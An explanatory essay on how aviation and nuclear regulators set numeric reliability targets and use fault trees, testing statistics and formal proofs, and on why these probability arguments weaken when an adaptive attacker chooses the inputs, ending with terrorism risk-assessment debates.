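# Formal Verification and Numeric Reliability Targets for Systems Under Attack

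## How do aviation and nuclear power show that a system is safe enough?

Formal verification and numeric reliability targets are two ways of arguing, before anyone depends on a system, that it will not fail in a way that matters. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, which a computer usually checks, that a system has a stated property in a stated model of its environment. A reliability target is a numeric limit on how often a system may fail, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The standard examples of numeric targets come from civil aviation and nuclear power, whose engineers developed the methods mainly to deal with accidental causes of failure, such as worn-out parts, lightning and design mistakes. A system under attack differs because someone is trying to make it fail. Understanding how the methods work without an attacker makes it easier to see what an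 attacker changes.

### Hazard analysis and the one-in-a-billion ceiling

Showing that a system is safe enough starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the system could cause harm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, describes current US practice for airliners in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Engineers consider each of the airplane's functions, such as braking or showing the pilots their altitude, and ask what would happen if it stopped or worked incorrectly. They grade each outcome, called a "failure condition", by severity, and the grade sets the highest acceptable probability.

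| Grade | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

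Each of these is an average, equal to the number of times engineers expect the failure to occur over the lifetimes of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly.

The 10⁻⁹ figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA keeps this value because airplanes certified this way have had an acceptable safety record in service, and does not present it as a forecast of accident rates.

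Besides meeting the numeric target, a system must have no single failure that can lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree connects a failure condition to the parts that could cause it. The analyst writes the failure condition at the top and works down, asking at each level what would have to happen for the event above to occur. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a close approximation when the numbers are small.

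Suppose a reactor has two cooling channels, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails to start with probability 10⁻⁴. The core loses cooling only if both fail. If the two failures are independent, the probability is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose both channels draw water from one tank, which is empty with probability 10⁻⁷. An OR gate adds this to the first result, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The shared tank accounts for about 91% of the risk, even though it is a thousand times more reliable than either channel.

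An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and follows the plant forward through each safety system that ought to respond, with one branch for success and another for failure. Say the pipe breaks once in a thousand reactor-years. The reactor should then shut down, which fails with probability 10⁻⁵, and the cooling should start, which fails with the probability just calculated. Two paths end in a damaged core:

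- The pipe breaks and the reactor does not shut down: 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year.
- The pipe breaks, the reactor shuts down, and the cooling fails: 10⁻³ × 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per reactor-year.

Analysts repeat this for every initiating event on their list and add the results. The whole process, called probabilistic risk assessment, estimates total risk by listing accident sequences and multiplying and adding their probabilities.

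Regulators check individual faults as well as the overall probability of catastrophe, because multiplying probabilities can give a very small number even when one of the protections is weak. The FAA's circular includes a worked fault tree in which seven combinations of faults each lead to catastrophe. Their total probability is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is under the ceiling, but the design still fails. One combination includes a hidden fault that could go unnoticed for 1,000 hours and is present with probability 4 × 10⁻³, while a separate rule limits that probability to 1 × 10⁻³. Another part of the tree fails because the remaining protection is too weak once a hidden fault is present.

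### Limits on core damage

The most common safety measure for reactors is core damage frequency, the probability per reactor-year of an accident that damages the core. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares the criteria that different countries use. The United States and Japan each have an objective of 10⁻⁴. A common benchmark is 10⁻⁵, which several countries apply to new plants, with 10⁻⁴ for existing ones, and the Netherlands sets a limit of 10⁻⁶. Switzerland writes its limit for existing plants into law. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no number.

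In the United States, the figure guides decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) covers requests to change a plant's licence. If a change would add less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year to core damage frequency, NRC staff will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total. If it would add between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the operator must reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The thresholds for large early releases of radioactive material are ten times stricter. The NRC describes all these boundaries as indicative and deliberately left them blurry because the calculations are not exact enough to support a sharp line.

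The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the history of the American number. Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, engineers had no method for estimating the risk of this type of reactor in numbers and relied on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents. In 1983 the Commission adopted a design objective of less than one large core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation, but it left this objective out of the final policy in 1986. That policy instead limited the risk of death to people living near a plant, from accidents and from cancer, to 0.1% of the risk they already face from other causes. The 10⁻⁴ figure is still used as a stand-in for the cancer goal, because core damage is much easier to calculate than deaths.

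### Which numbers rest on data

The best-founded numbers are for components at the bottom of the tree, such as pumps, valves and relays, which exist in large quantities and fail often enough for operators to keep records. But the FAA cautions that even component data are not typically precise enough for accurate estimates. This is why it states its ceilings as "on the order of" a value, and why a calculated result can exceed 10⁻⁹ by up to a factor of three and still pass. Human error is harder to quantify. Reactor analysts assign probabilities to it, while the FAA does not consider such estimates feasible for flight crews and relies on engineering judgment and trials instead.

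The number at the top of the tree is calculated, because core damage is too rare for anyone to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁵ by counting events. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC, describe probabilistic risk assessment as essentially a modelling approach. In an earlier study of five US plants, the NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ because of the remaining uncertainties.

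Software does not fit this scheme, because a program does not wear out and any mistake in it is there from the first flight. The FAA therefore classes mistakes in requirements, design and implementation as errors, which may cause failures but are not failures themselves. It handles them through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors, done more rigorously where the consequences are worse. The accepted guidelines for aircraft software are DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA. Developers trace each requirement through the design and the code to the tests. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that the most critical software also needs tests that reach every entry and exit point and produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and of each condition inside those decisions.

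This evidence shows how carefully a team worked and how thoroughly it tested, but it does not give a failure rate for the software. An applicant can therefore claim 10⁻⁹ for a system whose hardware has a calculated failure probability but whose software has only a record of good process. Testing alone cannot establish the software's failure rate, because it would take far more hours than any test programme could run.

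### Formal verification

A proof offers a different kind of evidence. Formal verification makes a claim with three parts: system S has property P in environment E.

- S is a mathematical description of the system, which may be the program code itself.
- P is the specification, the precise statement of the property that the proof should establish.
- E is the environment model, the assumptions that the proof makes about hardware, inputs, users and attackers.

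Goodloe gives the usual form for a program: if a condition ψ holds at the start and S runs, then S will finish in a state where φ holds. Here ψ belongs to E, and φ is P.

An airplane might have three flight computers and a small program that passes on any value that at least two of them agree on. P might be "the value passed on is correct", and E might include "at most one computer is wrong at a time". A proof that E implies P covers every combination of inputs that E allows, including ones no tester would think to try. If two computers are wrong at once, E no longer holds, so the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the airplane.

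Such proofs can run to many thousands of steps, too many for a reader to check reliably. A proof checker is a program that takes the statement and the proof and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of the logic. The checker examines only the steps, so the proof can come from a person, a search program or an AI model. Other verification tools search for the proof themselves, and when P is false they can often return a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates P.

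The checker cannot establish that P is what people wanted, or that E matches the world. The proof also holds in practice only if its trusted base, which includes the hardware, the compiler and the checker itself, works correctly. Still, Goodloe reports that developers of aircraft software increasingly use formal tools for certification credit, meaning that regulators accept the results as part of the evidence.

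DO-178C and formal verification both need a specification precise enough to check against, and many uses of machine learning do not have one. A developer may have gigabytes of labelled bird pictures but no statement of what makes a bird a cardinal. Writing around 2022, Goodloe found that civil aviation and nuclear power had no regulatory guidance for AI whose behaviour is not predictable at certification, though standards committees were working on it. The FAA's circular of August 2024 lists standards for software, electronic hardware and information security among its related documents, but none for machine learning. Goodloe was more hopeful about tasks such as collision avoidance, where engineers already know how to specify what the system should do.

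### Four assumptions

The calculations depend on four assumptions: that engineers can list the possible failures, that the causes of failure do not change in response to the defence, that failure rates are stable, and that parts fail independently or in ways engineers can model. Proofs depend on similar assumptions, but include them in E.

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that public safety depended on three factors, the first of which was "recognizing all possible accidents". Current NRC guidance uses the term completeness uncertainty for the uncertainty caused by accidents missing from an analysis. It acknowledges that the size of this uncertainty is difficult or impossible to determine, because nobody has analysed the risks involved. Analysts do find new accidents to include. For example, the five-plant study mentions failures of the seals on reactor coolant pumps,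 a route to core damage that was less well recognised in 1975. Aviation has the same problem, because the completeness of a hazard assessment depends on the judgment of the engineers who carry it out.

Accident analysis assumes that the causes of failure are indifferent to a system's defenses, and this seems so natural that documents rarely argue for it. For example, the chance that lightning strikes an airplane does not depend on how well its cables are shielded. Where the assumption would be false, as with sabotage, regulators tend to exclude the case by definition. The FAA's term "external event" covers gusts, ice and bird strikes but not sabotage. France's core damage limit for new plants covers technical failures, human failures and natural hazards, but excludes malicious acts. A later NRC paper on the US safety goals also excludes sabotage from their scope. Reactor regulators deal with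 attackers separately, by describing the attacker a plant must withstand (the design basis threat). As early as 1980, the NRC's advisory committee named sabotage, along with earthquakes and multiple failures, as a reason it would be hard to show with very high confidence that large fuel melts were much rarer than 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

When failures and initiating events occur at stable rates, engineers can use past records to estimate a plant's future risk. The NRC guidance lists two models among widely accepted practices. One assumes a constant probability that a standby component fails when called on. The other, a Poisson model for initiating events, assumes that events arrive at a steady average rate and that one does not make the next more likely. Both are reasonable for a well-maintained pump. The FAA allows applicants to use the service history of similar equipment if they identify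 the differences and justify why the history still applies.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that failures are independent, and engineers examine that assumption the hardest. In the two-channel example, suppose that one channel failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables both channels at once. The chance of losing both is then about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the original answer, even though each channel is as reliable as before. The FAA treats any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Applicants therefore look for shared causes in equipment installed close together, in outside events such as a burst tire or a fire, and in common mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. The NRC guidance describes two defences against shared causes: dealing with the cause itself,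 or removing whatever couples the parts together. These methods work reasonably well for accidents, because many shared causes are physical and experience gradually reveals them.

Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of what they assume an attacker knows, wants and can do. It serves the same purpose as the assumptions about weather and wear in an accident analysis. But unlike weather and wear, an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes method in response. If engineers improve a system's shielding, for example, the attacker may well go in through the maintenance laptop instead.

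Regulators have mostly kept safety and security apart, though less so in the newest US rules. In March 2026, the NRC affirmed an optional licensing route for advanced reactors. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, this route makes probabilistic risk assessment central to security planning as well as to safety classification and emergency planning.

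## How rare a failure can testing demonstrate when nobody is attacking?

A program in a given state responds to a given input the same way every time, so each input either triggers a bug or does not. Its failures can be treated as random only because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive. If a program fails on one in a million of the inputs it receives in use, its failure probability is 10⁻⁶ per input. Testers can estimate that probability by running the program on inputs in the same proportions as in real use and counting the failures.

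### The 3/n rule

Suppose a program fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. Testers who see no failures can rule out any value of p that would make that result unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

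The same rule applies to hours of operation. Supporting the aviation ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Even this much testing is enough only under the strict conditions set out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). The failure probability must stay constant, testers must notice every failure, and the inputs in future use must follow exactly the same distribution as those in the test. Some critical software, for example, has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination is missing from the test records but occurs now and then in a new installation, the software will keep failing there, however many hours it has previously run without failure. Conditions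 that nobody recorded can matter too. In one assessment, the software soon stopped working as intended after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although the developer had been sure that it did not depend on GPS signals.

Trials may also not be independent. When one success makes the next more likely, a long run without failures is weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a nuclear plant's protection system and finds that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

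### Waiting for failures

The classic treatment of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that just meets it.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
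|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few to tell a good system from a bad one. Suppose the testers accept a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the target and a 1% chance of passing one that fails ten times as often. They must then wait for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that such systems would usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

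Reliability growth models seem to offer a shortcut. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and start again, and the model estimates the latest version's failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In program A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The trend they fitted implies that each fix makes failures about four times rarer.

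A system that handles ten inputs per second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so the target allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, A1 would reach that probability after 23 fixes. But each bug takes about four times as long to find as the one before, and bug 23 alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The extrapolation saves very little testing, because testers still have to find nearly all of the rare bugs before the model predicts a low enough rate.

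### Separately written versions

Engineers make hardware more reliable by duplicating it, and some have tried the same with software. Several teams write their own versions of a program from one specification, and a voter outputs the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. Testers could support the one-in-a-million figure for each version with three million runs without a failure, which would take about five weeks at that rate.

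The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻² per hour. Hardware engineers can defend it by pointing to separate boxes, separate power supplies and shielding. But programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and physical barriers can't stop two teams from misreading the same requirement.

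Experiments cannot establish independence at these levels either. The voted system fails whenever two versions give wrong answers together, so showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours means showing that joint failures are at least that rare. That takes as much testing as testing the whole system directly. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independence would put the joint failure rate of any two at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate a system failure rate about 300 times too low.

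Experiments can refute the assumption that versions of a program fail independently, but only for less reliable programs. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together so much more often than they would have if their failures were independent that the researchers rejected independence with 99% confidence. Even if the failures had appeared independent, engineers would have learned little about flight software, because such an experiment produces data only when a program fails fairly often.

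### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about a program before testing it, such as how carefully the team worked and how similar programs have performed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that combining such evidence with test results supports stronger claims than testing alone, but that these claims would still fall short of what some real applications needed, often by several orders of magnitude.

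Assessors usually combine the evidence by Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, which is the probability they assign to each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. A simple prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the chance of m more successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With this prior, a program that has run for a billion hours without failing has about an even chance of running another billion without failing.

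Few assessors can justify a complete prior, yet when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on it. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation finds the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) show that an assessor with the equal-likelihood prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands, while one who commits only to that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rate needs 46,861.

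In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. If the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor is already 90% confident that they succeeded, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million.

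In the worst case behind these figures, a car that meets the developers' goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only slightly worse than the claimed limit. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal and p for the limit. For a test without failures, the mileage needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Prior confidence enters the formula only through a logarithm, so it reduces the required testing less than one might hope. For the aviation ceiling of p = 10⁻⁹ per hour, an assessor who is 90% confident that the true rate is no more than 10⁻¹¹ still needs about 750 million hours of testing, or 86,000 years on one unit. The requirement drops to zero only when θ reaches 95%, which means the assessor already believed the claim before the test began. Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of testing supports a limit stricter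 than ε, because the assessor's stated beliefs give no reason to expect a lower rate.

A failure during the test can be even more damaging. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Suppose the assessor's beliefs do not rule out that a good monitor almost never makes one of these mistakes. If the monitor then makes that mistake once, in the worst case no amount of later success can restore the assessor's confidence. An assessor whose records show that a failure occurred, but not which kind, would instead calculate a finite recovery time. Less detailed records can therefore make a system look safer than the full record would justify.

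### Where testing does give a number

Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. At 0.1 seconds per test, a system that receives one input per hour would need about 32 years of testing to meet their target, and one that receives an input per month would need 16 days. The exception does not cover flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs per second. Butler and Finelli also warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

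In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues for measuring software reliability where possible. Ashmore notes that 4.61 million successful tests support, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ per demand, and suggests that much of the software embedded in equipment is small enough for millions of tests. Some programs can even be tested on every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, which a 32-core computer could check within a day.

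Even a rough estimate can improve a design. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if a mechanical part with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ breaks, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is 10⁻². If analysts give the program an implausibly low rate such as 10⁻³¹, the single part appears to be the main danger and engineers will concentrate on improving it. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the pair's failure rate is 10⁻⁴, making it ten times as likely to fail as the single part. This is a good argument for honest estimates in fault trees, but it does not make a rate of 10⁻⁹ easier to demonstrate. Ashmore concedes that continuously running software is much harder, since the same calculation requires 4.61 million hours.

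Simulation lets assessors run many more tests, but they then have to trust the simulator. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the self-driving car company Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion. The simulated total is far above the 275 million miles in the earlier example, but it supports the same claim only if the simulated roads match real ones and the software that scores the results catches every failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that faster computers have shifted the doubt from the number of tests to the equipment that runs and judges them. They also reject the common reading of their 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that assessors can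 collect about it.

### What the 10⁻⁹ figure does for software

For complex flight software, the 10⁻⁹ figure determines how rigorously developers must work, but nobody measures whether the software meets it. Service experience cannot show this before certification, and may not afterwards. The FAA accepts a catastrophic failure condition if it is "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. If a fleet flew 100 million hours without such a failure, the 3/n rule would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

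Other industries do much the same. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics in general, sets a numeric reliability requirement for each grade of safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that, for software, it recommends development methods instead of requiring developers to demonstrate that reliability.

Engineers disagree about whether this is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners refuse to assign probabilities to design mistakes, because they think doing so wastes resources and invites self-delusion. Others defend certifying systems without demonstrating 10⁻⁹, on the grounds that it cannot be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They argue that careful development is evidence that a program may have no dangerous bugs, and that assessors should state how probable they think that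 is. They found little hard evidence on which to base such a judgment, even for formal verification, because nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

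## What happens to a failure probability when an attacker chooses the inputs?

A failure probability is an average over the inputs that a system receives. Let q(x) be the share of ordinary use made up of input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability per input is then

p = Σ q(x) f(x),

added up over every possible input. Testers draw their inputs from q, but an attacker ignores q and picks x. If the attacker knows one input on which the system fails, the probability of failure is 1, however small that input's share of ordinary use.

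Suppose a program mishandles one of a billion equally common inputs. Each ordinary use has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering the flaw, and testers who run 300 million random inputs have about a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who knows which input triggers the flaw can make the program fail every time.

When an attacker chooses the inputs, the risk depends on whether a failing input exists and whether the attacker can find and deliver it. A low failure probability p is weak evidence about either. Even a blind search may find a failing input. An attacker who runs a copy of the program at 1,000 inputs per second can try a billion in less than 12 days, and the owner of the real system sees only the input that works. Reading the code can be much faster. If the program fails when a particular field equals 123,456,789, random tests will rarely include that number, but anyone with the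 code can find it in the comparison. Testing on realistic inputs also tends to remove the common flaws first, so the flaws left for attackers are ones that ordinary use seldom triggers.

### Retries

Attackers can often afford to fail many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁴, this gives:

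| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

In the last row, the number of attempts that gives an attacker a 95% chance of getting in equals the number of failure-free trials needed under the 3/n rule to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

Whether a system meets a limit stated per hour therefore depends on how fast the attacker works. At one attempt per second, an attacker with a 10⁻⁴ chance of success per attempt succeeds about once every 2.8 hours. To limit successes to 10⁻⁹ per hour at that speed, the defender would need a probability below 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per attempt. If the attacker rented ten times as many computers, that probability would need to be ten times lower.

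Real attempts are often not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Someone guessing a random four-digit code can avoid repeating guesses and is then certain to succeed within 10,000 tries. A failure probability of 10⁻⁴ might instead mean that one installation in 10,000 has a particular flaw. Repeating the attack on an installation without the flaw then achieves nothing, but an attacker willing to accept any victim can try 10,000 different installations and again has a 63% chance of success.

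Limiting attempts lowers an attacker's chance of success against each target, but attackers can get around the limit by trying many targets. If a bank card locks after three wrong guesses at its four-digit code, a thief has a 0.03% chance of guessing the code. A thief with 3,333 stolen cards has a 63% chance of guessing the code for at least one.

### Redundancy

In the earlier example, multiplying the failure probabilities of two independent cooling channels gave 10⁻⁸. If one attack works on both channels, the second fails whenever the first does, so the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴, the same as for a single channel. Over 10,000 attempts, the attacker's chance of success is then 63% instead of 0.01%.

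Shared causes may account for only a small part of accidental failures, such as the one in a hundred assumed earlier, but an attacker can target only these, for example by tampering with a software update that goes to both channels. Separately written programs have the same weakness, because an attacker with copies of them could search for inputs that make several versions fail together, like those in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

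Two channels with nothing in common may still give less protection than the product of their failure probabilities suggests. Suppose each channel takes 10,000 attempts to break on average, and the attacker can tell when the first has failed and keep it from recovering. Breaking one and then the other takes 20,000 attempts on average, whereas breaking both with the same attempt would take 100 million. Defenders can recover some of the lost protection by repairing the first channel before the second fails, or by hiding whether an attempt worked.

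### The probability that someone attacks

These calculations all assume that an attack has already begun. A full probabilistic risk assessment also needs an estimate of how often attacks begin, which goes at the start of its event trees. Norman Rasmussen, who led the Reactor Safety Study, said in 1976 that he did not believe analysts could quantify security risks with these methods. *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* (Wyss, 2022) explains that Rasmussen thought attacks lacked statistical properties that the methods require, such as randomness.

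In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the assessment's event tree, which ran from the decision to attack through to the consequences. Experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a given target, choose a given pathogen and acquire it, much as they might estimate the probability of an earthquake or a reactor failure.

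Parnell, Borio and colleagues argue that multiplying so many small probabilities makes serious threats look negligible. They suggest that the same method would have rated the risk of the September 11, 2001 attacks as insignificant. This argument is weaker than it seems, because describing attacks in more detail makes each scenario less probable but need not change the total across all scenarios. A more serious problem is that the probabilities stay the same when the defence changes.

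A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, raised this problem when it reviewed the assessment in 2008. It concluded that the analysis should calculate the probabilities of terrorists' choices rather than take them as inputs, because terrorists watch defensive preparations and adjust to them. It recommended removing the stage of the event tree that gave the frequency of attacks. It also recommended removing the stage for repeated attacks, because every assumption in the model would change after the first attack. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected these and other faults. It still considered probability theory suited to the task and wanted DHS to use other models in addition to event trees.

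In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) objected that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. DHS also thought that the committee's alternatives made terrorists too clever, because they assumed that an attacker always knows which early choices will eventually do the most harm. Even the US government could not always predict that after a decade of work on consequence models. A simpler analysis that DHS ran in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend much on the calculation method, but it is weak evidence about what terrorists would do, because both analyses belonged to the same assessment.

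The risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt supported DHS with a poll of experts and a literature review, which DHS (2008) attached to its response. In 2010 they and three colleagues published a general defence of using these methods for terrorism. They argued that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural hazards or engineered systems in this respect. They measured risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the consequences of success.

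A defender can reasonably treat an attacker's decision as uncertain, much as testers treat the next input as random. But the defender also needs the failure probability to help choose a defence.

### When the attacker learns more than the defender

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with simple examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and so chooses the third. The ranking is self-defeating because whichever attack the experts rank as most likely has zero probability.

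An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who is unsure what will work might copy the attack that experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts will then be right whichever attack they rank first, so a random ranking would be just as accurate.

Both examples require the attacker to know the defender's estimates, so secrecy would prevent the problem, but it does not help in Brown and Cox's main example. In that example, an attacker can strike one of two ports. An attack would succeed with probability 0.3 at port A and 0.6 at port B, and both sides know this. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which reduces deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which reduces them to 200,000 at either port. The attacker cares only about succeeding.

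A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and spends the whole budget there. But suppose the attacker can investigate B first and find out for certain whether an attack would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker strikes B. With probability 0.4 it would not, so the attacker tries A and succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected number of lives saved is:

- If the defender protects only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
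- If the defender splits the budget: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The conventional analysis went wrong because it predicted the attacker's choice from what the defender knew, although the attacker would choose later and know more. The success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct, and nobody leaked anything.

Brown and Cox consider two other cases. If the attacker can't learn anything decisive, the attack falls on B and protecting B alone is right. If the attacker can investigate both ports, and picks A when both attacks would work, the attack falls on A with probability 0.3 and on B with probability 0.42. Otherwise the attacker stays at home. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

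| Ports the attacker can investigate | Protect A | Protect B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Every attack that goes ahead in the last case succeeds, so Brown and Cox's numbers give 720,000 expected deaths without any defence, compared with 600,000 if the attacker could investigate neither port. This contradicts their description of the last case as the lowest risk to the defender, which they base on its being the only case in which there may be no attack.

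### Choosing without a single probability

A defender who does not know which row of the table applies can use robust optimisation. The defender first lists all the attack probabilities consistent with the evidence, called the "uncertainty set". The defender then calculates the highest expected loss for each defence across the set, and picks the defence where this loss is lowest. Here the highest expected losses are 612,000 deaths for protecting A, 342,000 for protecting B and 144,000 for splitting, so the defender splits.

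Splitting is the cautious choice, but if the attacker cannot investigate either port, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B. A defender could also decide to split using ordinary probabilities. If the attacker has a chance r of being able to investigate B, and otherwise can investigate neither port, expected deaths are 60,000 + 120,000r for protecting B and 120,000 + 24,000r for splitting. Splitting is therefore better if r is above 62.5%.

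The example is therefore a reason to include what the attacker may learn, and Ezell and colleagues could accept that and still use probabilities. Robust optimisation is most useful when nobody can justify a value for r.

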